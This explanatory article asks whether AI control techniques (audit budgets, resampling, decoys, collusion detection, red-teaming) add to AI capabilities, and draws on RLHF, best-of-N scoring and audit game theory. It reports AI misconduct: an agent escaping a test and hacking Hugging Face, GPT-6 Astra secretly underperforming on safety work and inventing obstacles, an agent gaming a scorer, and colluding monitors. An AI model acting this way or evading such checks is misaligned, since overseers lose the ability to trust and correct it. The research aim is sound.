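# AI control research that adds little to AI capabilities: audits, re-runs, decoys, collusion checks and red-team tests

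## What AI control research is and which parts are at issue

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to cause harm. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term in December 2023, according to *AI Control: How to Make Use of Misbehaving AI Agents*, an explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Most of the work concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human involvement. Under the standard in Redwood Research's *AI Control*, an AI is under control only if it could not cause damage even with goals badly at odds with its developer's.

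Some methods from this research also improve AI products, which can speed up the development of the systems that worry the researchers. The clearest example is the monitor, a model or program that reviews an agent's work and flags what looks harmful. A monitor good enough to spot sabotage will probably also catch many honest mistakes. Five other techniques seem at first to have no such use: allocating an audit budget, re-running an agent, planting decoys and fake attacks, catching collusion between AI checkers, and testing safeguards with a red team.

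### Why plan for a model that works against its developer

Most developers' main hope is alignment, which means training a model to have good aims. According to CSET, alignment is meant to ensure that an agent never attempts to misbehave, while control is meant to ensure that any such attempt fails.

Nobody yet knows how to make alignment reliable. Developers encourage some outputs and discourage others rather than writing a model's goals in code, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour will result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the feedback can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making the answers more accurate. Second, a model can draw the wrong lesson from sound examples. When researchers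 trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place and then moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Testing catches some of these failures, but models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. CSET compares testing to a background check on a new employee, which is sensible but which an employer would want to back up with other steps. It is also not clear that the problem shrinks as models improve. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

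*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, which has two lines of defence. The first is to try to train an aligned model. The second is control, which means adding safeguards around the model that should limit the damage if the training has failed. Here the company treats the model as security staff would treat an untrusted insider.

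The approach also has a practical advantage. It is hard to establish whether a model has bad aims, since a model that has them might hide them, but researchers can test whether it could get past a given safeguard. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of the field's annual conference, presents this as control's main selling point. Because control depends on what models are able to do, a safeguard that holds against today's models may fail against much more capable ones. CSET notes that it may be hard to tell when that point has come, partly because the tests rely on adversaries of roughly human skill. Bengio and colleagues still call the field nascent.

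The events of 2026 give some reason to expect a hostile model, but they are hard to interpret. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. The agent was pursuing its testing goal at the time. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejected the word "rogue" in an interview for Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), because he thought the agent had cheated to do what OpenAI asked of it. METR, an evaluation nonprofit that had privileged access to the strongest internal models at four large companies, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents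 running without human knowledge.

OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. The model abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when the work was labeled safety research and about 16 percent when it was labeled capabilities research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one of the researchers, Marcus Williams, who had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as ethically dubious but avoids openly refusing them.

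None of this establishes that any existing model has a settled plan to harm its developer. OpenAI monitors the traffic of its internal coding agents, and it told *ControlConf 2026* that it had seen several kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. Most of the conference's main speakers thought most of the risk lay in the future. The case for control is therefore precautionary. It does not depend on knowing what was going on inside Astra, because a safeguard against deliberate sabotage has to work whatever the motive is.

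### The five techniques

Suppose a housing company has hired an electrician to rewire a thousand flats and can find no one else who would finish in time. The company suspects that the electrician may be leaving some of the flats dangerous on purpose, but once the walls are plastered, it can't tell a bad wiring joint from a good one by looking.

The company employs one senior engineer who can open up perhaps thirty walls. Those thirty are its *audit budget*, the limited number of items that careful and costly reviewers can check. Researchers on audit budgets study how to choose which walls to open, for instance the most suspicious ones, a random selection, or a mixture. AI companies face the same shortage on a larger scale. CSET points out that human staff cannot examine every change when thousands of agents write code around the clock. Shah and colleagues propose that a cheap system look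 at everything and pass only the most suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive one.

*Re-running*, or resampling, means starting the same model again from the same point many times to see how often it repeats an action. Suppose an engineer finds that an electrician left an earth wire unconnected behind a wall, and the company wants to know whether this was a slip or a habit. It can't send the electrician back to the morning of that job, with no memory of having done it, and watch the same work fifty times, but this kind of test is easy to run on a model.

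*Decoys*, which security specialists call honeypots, are planted opportunities to misbehave that do no harm if taken. The company might leave reels of copper cable in an unlocked store, apparently untracked, and count them every night. A *synthetic attack* is a made-up example of harmful behaviour used to test whether the checkers notice it, not to test the worker. Here the company's own staff would miswire an empty flat, with the supply switched off, and add it to the engineer's list to see whether the engineer reports the fault.

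Thirty walls is a small sample from a thousand flats, so the company hires a second electrician to inspect the rest. The two electricians trained in the same workshop, and the second may have agreed to pass the first one's bad work. *Collusion* means that a checker deliberately lets through the misconduct of the party it checks, and researchers try to detect it or make it harder. The problem arises in AI because the models that developers trust most tend to be older and weaker, and may miss what a stronger agent is doing. A developer may therefore want to use a strong model as an *untrusted monitor*, one that might itself be working against its users. Shah and colleagues accordingly require that any argument for a system's safety hold even if the monitors are misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they see.

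Finally, the company can pay a third electrician to try to get a dangerous flat past the whole inspection system. That electrician is acting as a *red team*, which means people or models assigned to play the adversary in a test of safeguards. For AI, the testers can instruct or retrain a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a harmful act and see how far it gets. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

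The comparison is inexact. The electrician and the inspector are different people, whereas an agent and its monitor may be two copies of one model. An electrician who has walked past the copper will remember it, but a freshly started model usually will not remember what happened in earlier runs. Evidence about how firms and public bodies catch dishonest people can suggest what might work for AI, but applying it to AI is always an inference.

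AI control includes a good deal more than these five methods. CSET's survey of the field covers limits on what an agent is allowed to access, records of everything it sends out of a data centre, and monitors that read its written reasoning.

### Capability value and differential development

A method's *capability value* is how much it helps AI systems do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. Monitors can have a lot of it. For example, Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, used to ask its user about every command, but it now has an "auto mode" in which a model decides which actions to permit. *ControlConf 2026* lists this mode among the control-like systems already in use, and customers presumably find it convenient. Capability value can also be low or even negative, since many safeguards use computing power and slow people down.

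A safety method is likely to have capability value if it has a *performance counterpart*, a method that works in the same way but that product engineers use to improve results. For example, a standard way to improve a model's output is best-of-N selection, in which the model makes several attempts at a task and a scoring model keeps the one it rates highest. The safety version keeps the attempt rated least suspicious. Because the two methods work in the same way, an advance in one is likely to help the other. In the electrician's case, the counterpart of an inspector who looks for sabotage is the ordinary quality inspector, who looks for poor work. The copper in the unlocked store has no obvious counterpart, because leaving it there does not improve the wiring.

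Research is *capability-neutral* when it improves safety without raising general capabilities, but the two are hard to separate. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, warns researchers that their work may speed up capabilities by accident. It gives the example of a more capable language model, which is better at avoiding harmful answers but may also be better at deceiving people. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which proposes a fund to pay for safety work, acknowledges that capability research and alignment research have no clean boundary. It suggests giving each project a number, ρ, for how strongly the work correlates with general capabilities. In the paper's model, safety funding speeds up AI development in proportion to ρ, with no speedup at ρ = 0. The fund would support only projects whose measured ρ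 falls below a fixed ceiling, so the proposal depends on measuring ρ well.

The wish for such research goes back to differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that bans would work, because a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built somewhere, and for the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people can influence the pace of different technologies and perhaps the order in which they arrive. For example, defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many powers can attack with it, and vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors should come before biological weapons.

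Bostrom's idea of differential development concerns the relative speed at which technologies advance. A safety method that helped AI capabilities a little and safety a great deal could still be worthwhile by that standard, so insisting that the five techniques be capability-neutral is stricter than differential development requires. (Bostrom uses the word "neutral" too, but for advances that help attack and defence equally.) Bostrom also counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, arguing that it could help with other risks and that its own dangers would have to be faced sooner or later anyway. Differential development does not by itself imply that faster AI is bad, and someone who rejects that separate premise has little reason to care whether control research is capability-neutral.

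### The question, and two routes to faster AI

For those who accept the premise, the question is whether control research would speed up AI development at all if funders and researchers limited it to these five techniques.

AI control research could speed up AI progress if its methods also improve capabilities. This depends on whether product engineers already use something that works the same way, and whether an advance in the safety version would carry over to theirs. The answer may differ for each of the five methods. For example, re-running an agent involves generating many attempts from the same starting point, as does best-of-N selection.

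Control research could also speed up AI development without making models more capable. If the housing company comes to trust its checks on the electrician's work, it may give the same electrician the contract for a hospital. The electrician is no better at wiring, but earns more money and can buy better tools. The equivalent for AI is the *deployment effect*, in which a safety method speeds up AI development by making stronger models acceptable to use or sell. Safety concerns can keep a model from being released. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety bar, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Advocates of control also present wider use as one of its benefits. CSET suggests that control could let national security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure adopt frontier AI that they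 could not otherwise use safely.

Control research could also have the opposite effect, because a company has a reason to delay if a decoy catches its model misbehaving or a red team easily gets past its safeguards. Which effect is stronger depends on how companies, customers and regulators respond to the test results, and nobody can learn that just by studying how a decoy works. A technique that is useless to product engineers might still be what persuades a hospital to buy the product.

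## When a safety method also improves performance

The best-known safety method that also greatly improves performance is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helped turn models that only continued a text into chatbots that people wanted to use.

A developer shows people pairs of answers from a model and records which answer they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how highly a person would rate any new answer. The developer then trains the first model by trial and error. The first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Collecting human judgments is slow and expensive, but the reward model can score a huge number of answers cheaply.

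### From alignment research to chatbots

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) explained why he worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it towards the actions they rated highly. He expected this to run into serious problems with advanced models, since people cannot always judge an action's consequences, and a deceptive model might do damage too fast for anyone to correct. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in the method's deeper problems. He wanted to get a simple version working so that people could study where it failed.

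The first project, in 2017, was surprisingly successful. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand, but a larger team took up the idea in 2018 and finished its first version for them in 2019. Christiano's group then refined the method until it seemed ready for products, and colleagues began to apply it. In June 2023, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, listed OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as uses of RLHF, while still treating it as an area of AI safety. Because the safety method is also the method that improves performance, any improvement to it serves both purposes.

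### The dispute over how much it sped up AI

Christiano argued that work on human feedback had only a small effect on AI progress, because developers could have got nearly the same results by training models to imitate good example answers, and others would eventually have adopted human feedback. A critic disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which appeared about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The critic argued that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, and that it accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. The critic also said that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and estimated that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

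Christiano instead thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was an assistant for ordinary users, whereas OpenAI had offered the earlier models mainly to programmers, and because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected the public to notice soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Neither side had much data. OpenAI had offered programmers two closely related models: text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, and the newer text-davinci-003, which used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was better by a real but modest margin. Other commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that the two models might also differ in their underlying training data. The comparison probably also misses part of the effect, because both models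 learned from human ratings in some form.

The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it with the next best technique after RLHF. If so, this suggests imitation was a poor substitute, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Part of this argument is about the deployment effect. A company can sell a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, even if the chatbot is no more intelligent than the one it replaces. The critic thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers could not control them finely enough, for instance to stop them saying controversial things. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that the underlying models were too weak.

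The two came closer to agreeing once they put their estimates on a common scale. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 percent, and Christiano accepted this. Christiano estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the $10 billion would go directly towards building general AI, and partly because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly changed the race between companies. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, so the share due to human feedback would be smaller. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work on human feedback and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

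All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. His more general argument is that safety researchers are a small part of a large field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to progress should be small. One commenter replied that if others would have developed the method anyway, his work had no benefit for safety either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a lot. This is fair, but it applies to the harm too, because the critic objected to doing things sooner.

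He also thought that holding the method back could have made things worse, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would then have come more abruptly. Whether he was right depends on how well the world would have used the extra time. Another commenter suggested that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush.

The dispute gives a rough sense of scale. The most successful AI product of its time used human feedback, and even the method's critic estimated that the whole product saved a few months at most. A technique with much less commercial use would presumably save less.

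### Keeping the best of several attempts

A reward model can also improve results without further training, through best-of-N selection. A model attempts a task N times, and the reward model scores the attempts and selects the one with the highest score. The attempts differ because the first model samples its words partly at random.

How much this helps depends on how often the model produces a good attempt and how reliably the scorer identifies it. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 98 percent for p = 0.226 and N = 16. Real models fall far short of this, because a model that fails a hard task once will often fail it every time. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a small open model attempted 500 real software problems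 16 times each. A randomly chosen attempt solved the problem 22.6 percent of the time. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on only 51.4 percent of the problems, which is the most a perfect scorer could have achieved.

Their own scorer reached 40.6 percent. An AI agent read the project's code and wrote a checklist for a good fix, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. A judge model marked each item as met or not met, and an attempt's score was the share of the total weight it earned. The scorer had no access to the reference solution or the hidden tests that decided whether a fix was correct. With a second model, one specialised in coding, the same method raised the result from 39.6 to 54.2 percent. A simpler method, in which a model just read each fix and estimated whether it was right, achieved much of the gain, reaching 37.1 percent with the first model and 50.2 percent with the second.

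Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) reported in *SWE-World* in February that choosing among eight attempts raised their coding agent's score on the same set of problems from 55.0 to 68.2 percent. Their scorer was a model trained to predict the results of software tests without running them. For each proposed fix, it wrote three simulated test reports, each ending with a pass or a fail, and the agent submitted the fix with the best average.

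However, this scorer was given the reference solution and the tests that decided the grade, which it would not have in a product. Two earlier scorers, which judged attempts from the record of the agent's work, raised the same agent only to 59.4 and 59.6 percent. The gain in ordinary use may be closer to four or five points, though the checklist results suggest that a better scorer could do more without being given the answer.

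A good scorer is also useful for training. Sun and colleagues used theirs to choose which recorded attempts to train the agent on, and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. When they used a less accurate version as the reward, the agent learned to submit short, invalid fixes that the scorer wrongly passed. A scorer that is harder to fool therefore has commercial value even for a developer who isn't worried about sabotage. Raghavendra and colleagues likewise say that a reliable checker both supplies the reward for training and improves results by picking the best attempt.

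The safety version of best-of-N selection, which keeps the attempt that looks least suspicious, needs the same machinery. But the benefit to products may depend on what the scorer checks for. One part of each checklist covered integrity, such as whether a fix had weakened the project's tests. Failed attempts usually did well on those items and lost marks for missing a requirement or changing the wrong amount of code. A scorer that checked only for cheating would probably have improved the results on those problems only slightly, because most of the failures didn't involve cheating.

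Checking can also raise output by saving people's time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), business customers who used the company's automated check on agents' actions shipped about 25 percent more code changes. This figure comes from comparing groups of customers, not from an experiment.

### Measuring spillover

Funders would benefit from a general way to measure how much a safety method improves capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that researchers report effects on capabilities alongside their safety results. They warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

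Suppose one method raises a model's scores on both safety and general tests by ten points, while another raises only the safety score, by four points. A paper that reports only safety scores makes the first method look better, although the second improves safety more relative to general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a form, the X-Risk Sheet, that researchers can use to analyse their own papers. Its weakness is that these researchers have a reason to find little spillover into general capabilities.

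Two years later both of them contributed to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tried to replace that kind of judgment with data. The paper examined whether the tests that AI companies and researchers use to show progress on safety measure something separate from general ability. Its title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

The study began with 12 ordinary tests of capability, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then used principal component analysis to find the set of weights, PC₁, for which the weighted sum of the columns varies most between models. The capability score of model i is that weighted sum, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score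 captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability tests was 67.5 percent.

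| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people tend to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers very hard science questions (used in research on supervising strong models) | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
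| Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked general capability. MT-Bench is relevant to the dispute about human feedback because that training aims to produce answers people prefer. More capable models did better on MT-Bench, as they did on most tests of knowledge. But they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and they contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

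Ren and colleagues also concluded that plausible arguments are a poor guide to which tests will track capability. They compared two standard measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. On the same set of questions, one measure had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy and the other only 20.1 percent. Judging the five control techniques by thinking about how they work could therefore be misleading.

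Still, the study did not measure spillover, which is the effect of a safety method on capability. To measure it directly, a researcher would have to test one model's general abilities before and after applying the method. A high correlation in the study means only that more capable models get higher safety scores. The correlations are useful as an indirect warning, because a team that tries to raise a score that tracks capability may end up doing capability research. The study also did not test any of the five control techniques.

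Later work gives reason to be careful with these correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels the unsafe ones, much as a monitor does. Across 20 models, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 (the maximum is 1) with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. General knowledge seems to help a model detect unsafe actions much more than it helps it avoid false alarms.

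The choice of models mattered as much as the choice of measure. That correlation of 0.16 was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only their first nine models. They also found that a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.690 on R-Judge's official score, higher than five of the 21 real models. Anyone who used this score to measure progress on monitors could be badly misled about safety, even before considering spillover.

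Safety tests also measure different things, so there is no single correlation between safety and capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias but had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. It is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. Ren and colleagues warned about a version of the same test in 2024.

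Safety scores can also correlate negatively with capabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a safety test may rightly rate GPT-5 below GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help design a weapon. A low or negative correlation of this kind does not mean that a method for fixing the safety problem would leave capabilities unchanged.

### How much safety research depends on capable models

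A 2026 analysis covered 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025. A language model rated how much each one's main result depended on access to frontier models, the most capable AI of the time. These ratings don't measure spillover from safety research to capabilities. Of the 477 papers and posts the model could rate, only 13, or 2.7 percent, needed frontier models. Another 32.9 percent benefited from stronger models without needing them, and the remaining 64.4 percent used weaker models or none. Control and monitoring had the highest share of work that needed frontier models, at 8.9 percent. One likely reason is that researchers can't learn much about a safeguard by testing it against a model too weak to get past it.

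The analysis measured how much safety research depends on capabilities. Spillover runs in the other direction, from safety research to capabilities, so the result is not direct evidence of it. For example, a control researcher may need the strongest available agent for an experiment with decoys and still contribute nothing to the development of the next agent.

The ratings are also uncertain. The author checked ten by hand, agreeing with the language model on five and differing by one step on a four-step scale on the other five. None of those ten was in the group that needed frontier models, so nobody has checked the 2.7 percent or the 8.9 percent against human judgment. When the author reworded the instructions to favour one conclusion or the other, the share needing frontier models in a sample of 100 ranged from zero to 5 percent. The finding that few papers needed frontier models therefore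 seems fairly reliable, but the figure for control is based on only a handful of papers.

### Three questions to ask of a technique

No existing measurement settles whether the five control techniques are capability-neutral. The cases of human feedback and best-of-N selection do suggest what to look for, and most of it is a matter of fact about what engineers do and what firms buy:

1. Do product engineers already use the method?
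2. Would its data or tools improve a model if a developer trained on them?
3. Would a firm pay for it if no model were hostile?

Even if a safety method has a counterpart that improves performance, improving the method may not matter much to engineers. Where many engineers already work on a method, a few safety researchers may add little to capabilities, as Christiano argued about human feedback.

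The second covers cases in which the method stays within the safety team but something it produces is used elsewhere. The scorer in SWE-World is an example, since it could both choose among finished attempts and supply the reward for training. A collection of agents' mistakes, with notes on what was wrong, might be valuable in the same way.

The third question separates protection against sabotage from ordinary quality control. A housing company that fully trusted its electrician would still pay for an inspector, but not for decoys. The question does not cover the deployment effect, which belongs in economic models of safety investment.

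The answer to all three questions is now yes for both human feedback and best-of-N selection. But before 2017, the answer to the first question, whether engineers were using the method, would have been no for human feedback on language models, because most researchers thought it impractical. Someone who asked only that question would have concluded that the work was harmless. The other two questions would have been a better warning, because the purpose of the method was to train models to do what people wanted, and firms will pay for that whether or not they worry about hostile AI.

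## Spending a limited audit budget, as in checks on benefit claims

A benefits agency that receives more claims than it can check has to choose which ones to check, like the housing company that can open only thirty walls. Dishonest claimants can adapt to its choice. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) worked out how such an agency should choose. Their example is Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a US programme that pays monthly cash to people who, among other conditions, claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The Social Security Administration, which runs SSI, estimates that it paid recipients about $65.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

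A benefit applicant knows what they own, but the agency must pay for an audit to find out. Similarly, an AI agent that submits code as sound work is making a claim, and a developer that distrusts the agent must either accept that claim or pay someone to check it. The comparison is weakest for arguments that depend on punishment.

### The audit rate that makes lying pointless

In the game that Das and colleagues study, each claimant has a true type, which fixes the payment they qualify for, and reports a type, which may be false. The agency announces in advance how likely it is to audit each type of claim. An audit always exposes a lie, and the liar then pays a penalty at least as large as the payment. If pay(k) is the payment for a claim of type k, p(k) the chance of an audit and pen(k) the penalty, the expected return from a false claim is

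pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k).

An honest claimant of type i receives pay(i) whether or not the agency audits the claim. Lying is therefore no better than honesty when

p(k) ≥ (pay(k) − pay(i)) / pen(k).

The agency has to audit more often when claimants gain more by lying, and less often when the penalty is larger. It never needs to audit the lowest claim, because nobody gains by making it falsely.

One of the paper's examples has only two types of claimant. A low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. The agency must then audit (2 − 1)/4, or 25 percent, of high claims. At that rate, a false high claim yields 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average, the same as an honest low claim.

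Claimants who are indifferent between lying and being honest might all lie, and Das and colleagues assume this worst case. In their example, the agency's net benefit per claimant is 0.25 at an audit rate of exactly 25 percent, if everyone claims the high payment, and almost 1.875 at a rate just above that, where everyone is honest. No rate is best, because the agency can always save a little by moving closer to 25 percent but loses its guarantee of honesty if it gets there. The paper's algorithm therefore looks for a policy that is as close to the best as the agency wants.

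### A budget that works only if people are already honest

Suppose 1,000 people apply, and half of them qualify for the high payment. If everyone is honest, the agency receives 500 high claims and needs to audit 125 of them. Nobody then gains by lying, so people stay honest.

But if all 1,000 people claim the high payment, 125 audits cover only 12.5 percent of the high claims. A false claim then yields 2 − 0.125 × 4 = 1.5 on average, more than the honest payment of 1, so the lying also persists. To rule this out, the agency must be able to audit slightly more than 250 of the 1,000 claims, because at exactly 250, or 25 percent, claimants do equally well by lying or being honest.

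With a budget between 125 and 250 audits, the result depends on what claimants expect each other to do. Suppose the agency can run 200 audits. If everyone else is honest, a liar faces a 40 percent chance of an audit and loses on average. But if more than 300 of the 500 low claimants lie, the agency receives more than 800 high claims, its audit rate falls below 25 percent, and liars gain on average.

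Das and colleagues assume that claimants will settle on whichever stable outcome is worst for the agency. Under this assumption, they prove that the agency's budget has a threshold of n × β, where n is the number of claimants and β is the gap between the two highest payments divided by the penalty for falsely claiming the highest. In the example, β is 1/4 and the threshold is 250. If the budget is at or below the threshold, no audit policy can rule out everyone claiming the highest type, and the agency does best by spending all its audits on those claims.

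If its budget is above the threshold, the agency can threaten to audit more when it receives more high claims than it expects. It counts the high claims before deciding how many to audit. If there are 500, as it expects, it audits a quarter of them. If there are more, it spends its whole budget on them. The agency must be able to carry out just over 250 audits, but it carries out only 125 if the threat works.

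This policy requires the agency to know how many people truly qualify, but an AI developer doesn't know how much of an agent's work is sound. For an agency that pays for each audit and doesn't know the true mix of claimants, the paper offers a method that learns over repeated rounds. Over time, its average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed policy. But losses can be high in the early rounds, which matters more if they are acts of sabotage rather than overpayments.

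The pessimistic assumption may be more realistic for AI than for benefit claims. Hundreds of low claimants who have never met would struggle to coordinate a lie. Copies of one AI model could behave alike without communicating, because they are the same program in similar situations. If one copy would cheat when it expected the others to cheat, the others probably would too. A developer should therefore plan its audit budget for the case in which every copy misbehaves at once.

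Trying to stop every lie is not always the best use of an audit budget. In the paper's simulations, when most claimants belonged to the highest type, the agency did better to let everyone claim it than to pay for the audits needed to enforce honesty. A developer might likewise tolerate an agent that exaggerates how carefully it tested some code, and save its reviewers for acts that could do serious damage.

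For AI, the least realistic assumption is that audits never fail, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes a simpler game in which inspections can fail. A violator gains l if not caught and pays a fine f if caught, and an inspection catches a violator with probability λ. People are indifferent between violating and complying when the inspection rate is l / (λ(l + f)), so halving λ doubles the inspections needed. In the benefits example, auditors who noticed only half of the false claims would have to audit 50 percent of high claims. If they noticed fewer than a quarter, even auditing every claim would not be enough. Subtle sabotage in software could easily be that hard to spot.

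### Inspectors who announce their plans

Mathematicians began studying these problems during the Cold War to help check compliance with arms control treaties. In Melvin Dresher's game, an inspector has a few visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected side can count the visits and may cheat in one period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution.

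Suppose an inspector can make one visit in three periods. If the inspector always visits in the first period, the other side can safely cheat later, and if the inspector always waits for the last, the other side can cheat earlier. The timing therefore has to be unpredictable, with some chance of saving the visit for later, because an unused visit still deters cheating. If the other side would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding, the inspector should visit in the first period with probability 1/4. If the visit is still unused, the inspector should use it in the second period with probability 1/3, and otherwise in the third.

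Von Stengel allowed for several violations of different value, such as thefts of nuclear material that eventually add up to enough for a bomb. He proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the payoffs, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which an inspector normally doesn't know. He also showed that the inspector gains by committing to the random schedule in advance. The other side then does best to obey the rules while any visits remain.

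*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea of commitment to organisations that monitor their own staff, such as a hospital looking for employees who snoop in patients' records. It builds on the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which society weighs the harm from crime against the expense of catching and punishing offenders. In the model, the hospital can audit only one of n record accesses, and it chooses the probability of auditing each one and a level of punishment. Punishment also harms the hospital, because a fearful workplace is less productive.

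Blocki and colleagues assume that the employee knows the audit policy, following the computer security principle that a safeguard should work even if the adversary knows how it works. Outside some edge cases, the best policy makes every target the hospital audits equally attractive to the employee, and never audits a target that is less attractive than those even without audits. The audit rates depend on what a dishonest employee stands to gain, not on how suspicious an access looks.

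A year later, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extended the game to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets. A manager may be responsible only for their own staff, for example, and a finance specialist may not be able to judge a breach of privacy. AI developers probably face the same limit. An engineer who can spot a hidden flaw in a network's defences may not be able to check a change to a training program, so a budget of thirty audits is in effect several smaller budgets, one for each kind of expertise.

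### Suspicious items or random ones

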